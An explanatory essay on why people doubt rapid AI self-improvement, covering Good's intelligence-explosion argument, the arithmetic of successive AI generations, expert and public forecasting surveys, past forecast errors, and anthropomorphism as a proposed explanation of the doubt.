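# Why people doubt rapid AI self-improvement: psychological and social explanations and how they have fared

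## Rapid self-improvement and what counts as underestimating it

Recursive self-improvement is the process of AI systems producing better AI systems, which are then better at doing the same. An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress, driven by recursive self-improvement, that would fit years of advances into months or less. Some people who study AI expect one. Many others, in and outside the field, doubt that it will happen or have never considered it. Since the mid-2000s, several writers who take the prospect seriously have tried to explain the doubt through psychology and sociology. They suggest that people picture AI as a kind of person, judge it on a human scale, underestimate growth when they extrapolate, or work in professions where the idea invites ridicule. Judging these explanations requires knowing exactly what the doubters doubt and what would show that they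 are mistaken.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published the classic four-step argument for rapid self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine", by which Good meant a machine far better than any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
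2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines are better designers again, and the cycle repeats. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), both quote the passage but stop just before the condition.

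Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog 2012) traced the idea to a 1949 lecture in which John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity, below which automata can build only simpler automata and above which they can build more complex ones. Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and Good himself had sketched the intelligence explosion in 1959.

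Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow rests on an assumption that Chalmers made explicit. Chalmers rebuilt the argument on three premises: people will create human-level AI, this will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that will soon lead to superintelligence, which he placed about as far above the cleverest human as the cleverest human is above a mouse. The last premise needs what he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He noted that the thesis could fail because intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish. If a 10% gain in one generation led to 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, each machine would still build a better one, as Good said, but the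 total gain would stay below 22% however many generations followed, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

A critic might also object that no single quantity called intelligence exists. Chalmers replied that the argument does not depend on one. It requires some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and it requires the abilities people care about to rise with that skill. Whether scientific skill, for example, would rise with programming skill is then a factual question, which he did not treat as trivial.

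### Possible, fast, dangerous

People who discuss Good's argument tend to treat three claims as one: that recursive self-improvement is possible, that it would be fast, and that it would be dangerous. But it could be possible without being fast, or fast without being dangerous.

Chalmers defended the possibility but claimed only a modest speed. By "soon after" he meant "within decades", though he thought "within years" a reasonable guess, and he set aside what he called defeaters, such as a disaster or a collective decision to stop. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive thirty years after human-level AI can therefore accept all his premises and still reject an intelligence explosion in the sense defined above. The current claim about speed is much stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a century of technological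 progress in just a few years.

Expecting rapid self-improvement is different from expecting it to be dangerous. Good, who originated the argument, saw the ultraintelligent machine as a hazard, but he opened his paper by stating that the survival of man depends on building one early. Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of catastrophe from AI, wrote that a very fast takeoff could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) argued separately that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would bring enormous benefit.

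When human-level AI will arrive is also a separate question. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, yet he believed in the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion and thought the argument for it deserved far more attention than academics gave it. Survey answers about whether people worry about AI's dangers, or when they expect machines to match humans, therefore provide little evidence of whether they doubt rapid self-improvement.

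### How long each generation takes

To isolate the claim about speed, suppose that each generation of AI builds the next, each is better than the last by the same percentage, and the first takes 12 months to build.

If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the times run 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, which add up to 12 / (1 − ½) = 24 months. However many generations one adds, all of them are complete before month 24. If every generation takes 12 months, progress is steady, and capability compounds at a constant rate, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If each generation takes longer than the last, improvement continues but keeps slowing.

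In general, if each generation takes *q* times as long as the previous one, the total time converges on 12 / (1 − *q*) months when *q* is below 1 and grows without limit when *q* is 1 or more.

| Each generation takes | First five generations | First ten generations | Limit of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| half as long (*q* = 0.5) | 23 months | just under 24 months | 24 months |
| 10% less time (*q* = 0.9) | 49 months | 78 months | 120 months |
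| the same time (*q* = 1) | 60 months | 120 months | none |
| 10% more time (*q* = 1.1) | 73 months | 191 months | none |
| 50% more time (*q* = 1.5) | 158 months | 1,360 months | none |

People who doubt the speed of self-improvement are taking a view about which row of this table is closest to the truth. Mathematically, the process either converges or it doesn't, but with a *q* of 0.9 it still takes ten years, which few would call an explosion. The middle rows are also hard to tell apart early on. The first two generations take about 23 months with *q* at 0.9 and about 25 with *q* at 1.1, so two careful observers of the same two years could easily disagree about whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

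Chalmers quotes the halving series from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, who has since marked the article obsolete. Yudkowsky reasoned that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, so once AIs do the work, each doubling of their speed halves the calendar time to the next. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's idea, because machines' speed and intelligence could each increase without the other. Nobody needs to believe the series would continue forever, since physics would stop it somewhere. The arithmetic shows only how soon the process would reach whatever limits exist.

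The size of each gain matters as well as the time each generation takes, and Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2013 with an analogy to the first nuclear reactor. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. In Enrico Fermi's 1942 pile, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. With the same *k* and no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky then described three outcomes for AI: a "fizzle" if *k* is below one, a "combustion" if it is slightly above, and an "explosion" if it is far above. He attributed the middle view roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, who had not confirmed that the description was fair. But Hanson's own forecast for a world with such machines was an economy that doubles every month to every year, so a person can reject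 the explosion and still expect change faster than any in history.

So someone underestimates rapid self-improvement if they assign too little probability to the upper rows of the table, given their evidence. Which row applies depends on the size of the returns. That is a technical question, and many doubters give technical reasons for their answer.

### What it takes to show a bias

Psychologists use the word "bias" for a systematic error, one that leans in a predictable direction. Showing that a bias makes people underestimate something takes three pieces of evidence:

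- (a) a measure of the truth, or at least of a better-informed judgement, against which the estimate falls short;
- (b) evidence that the bias operates in this particular judgement, and not only in laboratory puzzles;
- (c) evidence that removing the bias changes the judgement.

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes several classic experiments that meet the standard. In one, people estimated how many deaths various causes bring about. Mortality statistics supply (a) by showing that people overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. For (b), researchers counted reports of deaths in two newspapers and found that the errors correlated strongly with the coverage, at 0.85 and 0.89. This is good evidence that people judge by the examples that come easily to mind, though a correlation alone cannot rule out some other cause.

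An experiment based on a real lawsuit over a flood illustrates (c). Kamin and Rachlinski told one group only what a city had known beforehand, and 76% of them thought a flood so unlikely that the city needed no precautions. Of those who also learned that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. Withholding the outcome changed the verdict, but telling people to disregard it did not, since 56% of a third group, who knew about the flood and were instructed to avoid hindsight, still found negligence. Training sometimes works better than such instructions. In one study, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but 34% of the ranges missed it. After feedback and a long explanation, 19% missed it, still far more than the 2% that their stated confidence implied.

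Rapid self-improvement is a harder case in every respect. The outcome needed for (a) does not exist yet. One can instead use forecasts of earlier milestones that can now be checked, or the judgement of people with more knowledge or better forecasting records, but the two sides disagree partly about who those people are.

Loose explanations usually fail at part (b), because known biases push in both directions and, without evidence about this particular judgement, anyone can pick the bias that suits them. People tend to treat the worst event they remember as the worst that can happen, which would make them slow to expect an unprecedented change. People also find a story more probable when it has more detail. In 1982 professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than other forecasters gave to the break alone, even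 though two events together cannot be more probable than one of them. A vivid account of an AI rewriting itself overnight could gain credibility in the same way. Yudkowsky recognised this danger in his own past. He had once put a 90% chance on the creation of AI between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and by 2008 he called that statement "complete gibberish".

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

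A debunking explanation explains why people hold a belief in order to give a reason to distrust it. It can show that people's holding the belief is no evidence for it, but this doesn't show that the belief is false. Suppose a commentator dismisses rapid self-improvement because it sounds like science fiction, and would dismiss it with a probability of 90% whether or not it was on the way. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the dismissal is no evidence, and a listener should not change their view in either direction.

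In practice, bias is rarely so complete. If the commentator would dismiss the idea 90% of the time when it was false and 60% of the time when it was true, the ratio is 1.5, and the dismissal is still weak evidence against the idea. A debunking explanation also undermines only the beliefs that depend on the suspect process. If the same commentator has an argument about the supply of computer chips, the commentator's psychology doesn't affect how good that argument is.

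Debunking is legitimate when people cite the number of experts who hold a view as evidence for it, because how those experts formed their opinions affects how much weight their number deserves. The same applies to counts of people who believe in rapid self-improvement, since they may also have absorbed their view from colleagues, films or a taste for grand stories.

Yudkowsky stated most of this himself in a closing caution, which later users of his explanations tend to quote less than the explanations. He wrote that anyone who accuses others of a psychological error should first demonstrate their factual errors: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" His example was the speed of self-improvement. The journalist Joel Garreau seemed to regard a slow rise in machine capability as a more mature scenario than a sudden one. Yudkowsky objected that this is a technical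 matter and that "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve". He was defending believers against a doubter, but his objection applies equally when believers psychologize doubters. He also called research on overconfidence "dangerous knowledge", because people so readily apply it only to their opponents.

### Where the explanations began

When Good set out the argument for rapid self-improvement in 1965, he found it curious that people so seldom raised the point outside science fiction. Chalmers later suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off.

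The systematic explanations date from June 2006, when Yudkowsky sent drafts of two book chapters to several mailing lists on AI and transhumanism (*Two draft papers*, 2006). Both appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. The chapter on biases covers disasters in general and suggests that people do little about threats of extinction because they are overconfident, remember no past extinction, and have seen films in which someone always saves the world. *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) turns to AI and opens with the complaint that people decide too early that they understand it. In that chapter he blamed anthropomorphism, the habit of predicting how a non-human thing will behave as if it had a human mind. Muehlhauser and Salamon restated the wider case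 for academic readers in 2012, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* presented it to general readers in 2014.

All of these writers already took an intelligence explosion seriously, and none of them ran an experiment on people who did not. They inferred from laboratory findings about other judgements that the same errors affected this one. That is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but it does not meet any of the three parts of the test.

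## How many people doubt it and how past forecasts turned out

These explanations rest on the assumptions that most people doubt rapid self-improvement and that the doubters tend to underestimate AI. We can check both against surveys and past forecasts.

### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One question was about the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. Respondents chose one of five ranges for the chance that the argument is "broadly correct".

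| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |

The figures for 2016 and 2022 come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and those for 2023 come from its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In 2023, 2,778 people took part, but each saw only a random selection of the questions, and 299 answered this one. With so few answers, chance alone can shift a share by about five points either way, so the table shows no clear trend over the seven years.

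In the 2023 survey, 47% of respondents put the chance that the argument is right at 40% or less, and 29% put it above 60%. The median answer was "about even" in every survey. Because the field is split, writers can use the same results to emphasize either doubt or support. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, notes that a majority has always answered "about even" or higher. That majority was 53% in 2023, but 71% answered "about even" or lower.

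The wording makes it easier to agree in some ways and harder in another. Respondents only had to agree that the loop *could* have this effect, and the argument assumes that AI does nearly all the research, so a person who thinks AI will never get that far can still call it correct. But the argument also requires a tenfold speed-up in technology as a whole, including drug trials and power stations. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion only in software would have good reason to answer "unlikely".

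AI Impacts also asked two questions about how quickly change would follow "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. For machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The typical machine-learning researcher therefore expects a large change within decades, something like what Chalmers defended, but doubts that it would happen within two years. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial weight.

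In a survey from 2012 and 2013, experts expected superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI (Müller and Bostrom 2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, put one question to fellows of the American Association for AI, and 67% expected superintelligence someday, but more than 25 years away (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*). Hardly anyone seems to think self-improvement is impossible. When the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, 26.2% thought that AI systems capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, and 2.9% thought they never would (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). The sample is small and a news outlet chose it, so the exact percentages mean little.

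### How firm these opinions are

An estimate can show a bias only if it reflects a settled opinion, and many of these estimates do not. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could take over every *occupation*. The two events are nearly the same, but in 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone for tasks by 2047 and for occupations by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the 69-year gap.

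Even for the same event, forecasts depend on how the question is phrased. When AI Impacts asked in what year the chance of machines outdoing people at all tasks would reach 50%, the answers implied a wait of 17 years. When it named some future years and asked for the probability in each, the answers implied 34 years. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had already given "a great deal" of thought to when such machines would arrive. If a change of wording can double the wait, there is very little need for a psychological explanation of why researchers say 2047 rather than 2035.

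The samples also have gaps. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents and found no strong sign that people's opinions determined whether they took part. But people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. For the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, the response rate was 10%. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. These staff have the closest view of attempts to automate AI research and the most money at stake, so a survey that reached more of them would be better informed but less neutral.

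AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines could fully take over the jobs of truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. They put their own job last. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to go, they named computer and mathematical jobs most often (91 times), ahead of the sciences (77). Anyone who believes this will expect recursive self-improvement to start late, when machines already do most other work. The respondents know their job better than outsiders do, but surgeons might well put surgery last, and the survey doesn't show whether the researchers' answers reflect expertise or professional pride.

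### Economists, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on past questions) and members of the public. In 2025 it asked them which of three scenarios for 2030 would best match reality. In the "rapid" scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. Experts gave a 23% chance that this scenario would be the best match, but press coverage, such as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, reported the figure as the chance that it would happen. A reader pointed out the difference in a comment on the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute agreed to correct its wording. A world that falls somewhat short of the rapid scenario could still resemble it more than the others,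 so 23% is better read as an upper limit on the chance that all of it comes true.

The experts Gizmodo quotes gave reasons for doubt that have little to do with picturing AI as a person. One expected bottlenecks, perhaps thousands, in areas AI had not yet mastered, and expected them to become apparent only once everything around them sped up. Another remarked that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it".

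The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the panel had moved somewhat towards larger effects. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute set a high bar for AGI, defining it as a commercial system that beats the top tenth of professionals at nearly all the desk-based work in every white-collar occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming AGI does arrive, experts put the median date at 2050 and superforecasters at 2047.

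The public expected slower progress than superforecasters and experts did. The institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Panelists also forecast how much AI would change society by 2040, on a ten-point scale. Among those who took part in both 2025 and 2026, the average forecast rose by 0.39 points for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and only 0.07 for the public.

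None of these questions is about a feedback loop. The closest question comes from an August 2025 pilot study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute. It concerns *effective compute*, which combines the computing power that goes into a model with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and better algorithms halve the power needed for a given result, effective compute has risen fourfold. The question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration.

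Eight experts on AI forecasting gave a threefold acceleration a median probability of 20%, and ten superforecasters gave it 8%. Any tenfold acceleration in the same years would also be at least threefold, so a consistent forecaster can't consider a tenfold acceleration more likely than a threefold one. METR calls the results only suggestive because the groups were tiny and individual answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

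Both groups also estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. On that assumption, the superforecasters more than doubled their estimate, to 18%, while the experts stayed at 20.5%, almost closing the gap between the groups. Both still thought even a threefold acceleration was unlikely, so their doubt was mostly about what happens once AI can do the research.

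Forecasts of economic growth show a similar pattern. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from academic economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with official and private baselines of 1.7% to 2%. Respondents also forecast growth under a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days. Experts still forecast growth of only about 4%, and the economists 3.5%.

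At 4% a year, an economy doubles in about 18 years, whereas Hanson expected it to double every month to every year. Someone who forecasts 4% growth could still expect AI to advance quickly. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use. They also found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would advance.

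Differences within each group were larger than the differences between groups. This counts against the idea that doubt comes from the culture of a profession. If working among academic economists made people sceptical and working at an AI company made them believers, the two groups should differ more. But the finding concerns growth and employment, and the groups might differ more clearly on recursive self-improvement itself.

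### Forecasts that were too slow

Milestones that AI has already reached make it easier to check whether people underestimate it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Gizmodo, the experts said 2030 and the superforecasters said 2035. A Google system won gold in July 2025. One early result proves little, since a forecaster whose median estimate is 2030 may still give 2025 a fair chance. But the experts' estimate was five years too late and the superforecasters' was ten, so the superforecasters' good record on elections and wars evidently did not carry over to AI.

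The panel's 2026 forecasts began to look too low sooner. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. When the institute's survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was above the public's year-end forecast and close to the other two.

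Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from there. At only one doubling a year, a model would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, before every group's median date. For the public's median date of 2037 to be right, each doubling would have to take around eight years. A single measurement can mislead and the trend might break, but these forecasts look slow. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute similarly concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

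People who expect fast progress did better. At the end of 2024, a newsletter called the AI Digest invited its readers to forecast 2025, and 421 did. Half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly, for example in human extinction. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

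| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
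| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some of the increases were smaller than they look, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and to 24% on FrontierMath soon after the survey began. Still, the forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The largest errors were for Cybench and revenue, where the forecasts were too low. Some people's explanations of their Cybench forecasts suggest a common mistake, since they noted that the problems were hard but did not extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

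The low revenue forecasts are harder to attribute to careless thinking. Many respondents extended a trend of two- to threefold annual growth, but revenue then grew nearly fivefold. These respondents were among the most bullish people on near-term AI, so doubters are not the only ones who underestimate some of its effects.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Leading computer experts have a longer history of making the opposite error, predicting advances decades too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. That same year, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century.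 Neither prediction came true in time.

People remember failed forecasts because they are embarrassing, so a list of them is weak evidence of how often forecasts fail. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions more systematically and found that people tend to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this "moving horizon" but cautions that the data are limited and that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. If the date always recedes, it probably reflects what feels comfortably distant rather than evidence about AI.

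In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task was 45 years away in 2016, about 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. Each survey gave an earlier date than the last, which suggests that the earlier estimates were too late. Forecasters who expect to revise their estimate in the same direction again should do so now. But a sceptic can point out that the last two figures fall within the range of 15 to 25 years that people have been predicting for human-level AI for decades.

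The shift was also uneven. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in 2016 and again in later years. Grace and colleagues found that the predicted dates had moved later for 15 of them and earlier for only three, so later respondents thought many of the 2016 forecasts had been too optimistic. The predicted date for automating every occupation rose from 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, then fell to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

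Recent believers have also overshot. Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. By that date, the best system on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, still failed more than a quarter of them. The best-known fast forecast is the scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research completely in 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, from 80,000 Hours, describes how the scenario's huge coverage that year and confident statements from heads of AI companies shifted the general mood.

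*AI 2027* is unusual because it makes claims that readers can check early. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was still 80.9% at the end of the year. In February 2026 its authors graded their own predictions for 2025 and judged that measured progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, although most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. A scenario isn't quite the same as a forecast, however. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, at one point gave a median date of around 2031 for AGI.

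On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a short list of tests, also moved later between 2025 and 2026 and stood at August 2028 in July 2026. Opinion shifted back in November 2026, when the AI Futures Project issued an update called *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references. These are all changes of opinion, and since opinion shifted toward later dates and back within two years, it was probably less certain than it sounded each time.

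This history also gives people an ordinary reason to doubt. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions the field's reputation for failing to deliver on massive promises. Someone who doubts the next promise after seeing several fail is learning from experience. Their doubt can still be excessive, as it often has been about benchmark progress since 2022.

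### From benchmark scores to a feedback loop

Many people, including experts and superforecasters, have recently underestimated how fast AI would pass particular tests. Those errors don't show that they also underestimate the likelihood of an intelligence explosion. A forecaster can predict next December's test score by extending a trend line. Predicting an intelligence explosion also requires knowing whether AI that speeds up research will find the next improvements easy enough to keep the acceleration going, which people can disagree about even if they agree about every past score.

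Among the 421 forecasters of 2025, those who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 made more aggressive forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate. The others did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI explains how this can happen by comparing Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how much benchmark scores indicate about progress towards AI that can do everything. If Erdil is right, scores can keep rising as forecast without showing that Lifland is right.

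Good scores on research benchmarks don't settle the question either. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster, and by the end of 2025 the best AI score was above the human expert baseline. Epoch AI points out that the problems are "clean", with quick feedback and few things happening at once. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code, slower feedback and more things happening at once. In METR's pilot study, both groups agreed that they would learn little about acceleration from AI beating people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks, partly because many of them already expected that to happen by 2027.

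The missed forecasts matter for *when* a self-improvement loop could begin. Someone who thought AI would be unable to do serious mathematics until 2035 now has one less reason to think automated research is far off. The forecasts matter much less for how strongly the loop would run once it began, and many doubters base their case on that. The strength of the loop depends on *q* in the earlier table, the factor by which each generation takes more or less time than the last. Benchmark scores show how far AI has come, but measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research are more direct evidence about *q*.

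METR's question about effective compute at least has a deadline, because the two-year period must end before 2029. The answer may still be unclear then, because comparing models built years apart requires estimating how much more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer model, and no single benchmark covers so wide a range of ability. METR's solution is to imagine a panel of experts judging the value of each model's work.

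## Predicting machines by imagining people

The typical forecaster in METR's pilot study doubted that progress would speed up threefold even once AI could outdo human researchers. There may be good technical reasons for that doubt. But people who try to imagine an AI doing research might instead imagine a human researcher, who sleeps, takes years to learn a field and works on one problem at a time. They would then expect progress to continue at roughly its present pace. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI opens with the general tendency to predict how other minds will behave by imagining people. In 2025 he and Nate Soares extended this explanation to people who assume the opposite, that an AI must be a rigid machine.

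### From other people to machines

The explanation has five steps.

1. To predict other people, we imagine being in their place and notice what we would think, want or do.
2. This usually works, because their minds are much like ours.
3. An AI talks, plans and solves problems, so we predict it in the same way, often without noticing.
4. Whatever we don't deliberately change about the imagined AI stays human, including its motives, its limits and its pace.
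5. We then expect less of the AI than we would if we had considered how it actually works.

Yudkowsky defended the second step with evolutionary biology. Suppose a complex organ needs ten genes, and half the population has each one. Only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, so the organ would almost never work and natural selection could hardly favour it. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal within a species. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. People's minds also differ only superficially, so one person's mind is a fair model of another's. In human prehistory, the only powerful intelligences anyone met were other humans.

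This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI, which shares no ancestors with us. Yudkowsky wrote that any two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia. His claim covers all possible designs, but engineers don't pick designs at random. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so it can be reasonable to expect them to have some human traits, though which ones they have is a factual question.

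People can also predict minds without simulating them. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research relevant to children's use of voice assistants, distinguishes between simulating others with one's own mind and drawing more abstract inferences from knowledge. Someone who knows how developers train and run an AI can use that knowledge to predict what it will do. The explanation therefore needs evidence that people rely on simulation when they think about AI, and that it misleads them in a particular direction.

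### When people see minds in things

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living things, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, who escapes with the one she prefers. Even the student who kept almost entirely to geometry called the large triangle "he" near the end.

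The students presumably knew that they were watching shapes, so people can describe a thing in human terms without believing that it has a mind. Doing so isn't necessarily a mistake. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" in their own summary of the film, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. The experiment shows how readily people describe movement in human terms, but not that this leads them to false predictions, since nobody had to forecast anything.

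People anthropomorphise some things much more than others. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that three factors explain the differences:

- **elicited agent knowledge**, or how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply to the thing;
- **effectance motivation**, the desire to understand and predict it;
- **sociality motivation**, the desire for social contact.

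*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested the second factor in five studies. People anthropomorphised a non-human agent more when the researchers made it seem less predictable or gave them a stronger incentive to understand it.

If the theory is right, advanced AI should be easy to anthropomorphise, because it is hard to predict and a lot depends on predicting it. It also talks, and a human-like voice is one of the features that lead people to see robots as human-like, according to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*. AI researchers can reason from technical knowledge as well as from their own minds, but the position paper *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) argues that the same pressures affect experts. It uses anthropomorphism to help explain why people exaggerate how close AI is to general intelligence, the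 opposite of the error this section is about.

### Giving the AI human values

Most of Yudkowsky's own examples concern motives. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. To the artist the woman simply *was* attractive, so it seemed natural that the alien would want her, and the artist probably never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive. Yudkowsky imagined the artist defending the picture by arguing that advanced aliens would redesign themselves to prefer soft skin. This defence sounds like neutral reasoning about technology, but it repeats the mistake by assuming that the aliens would want to prefer soft skin.

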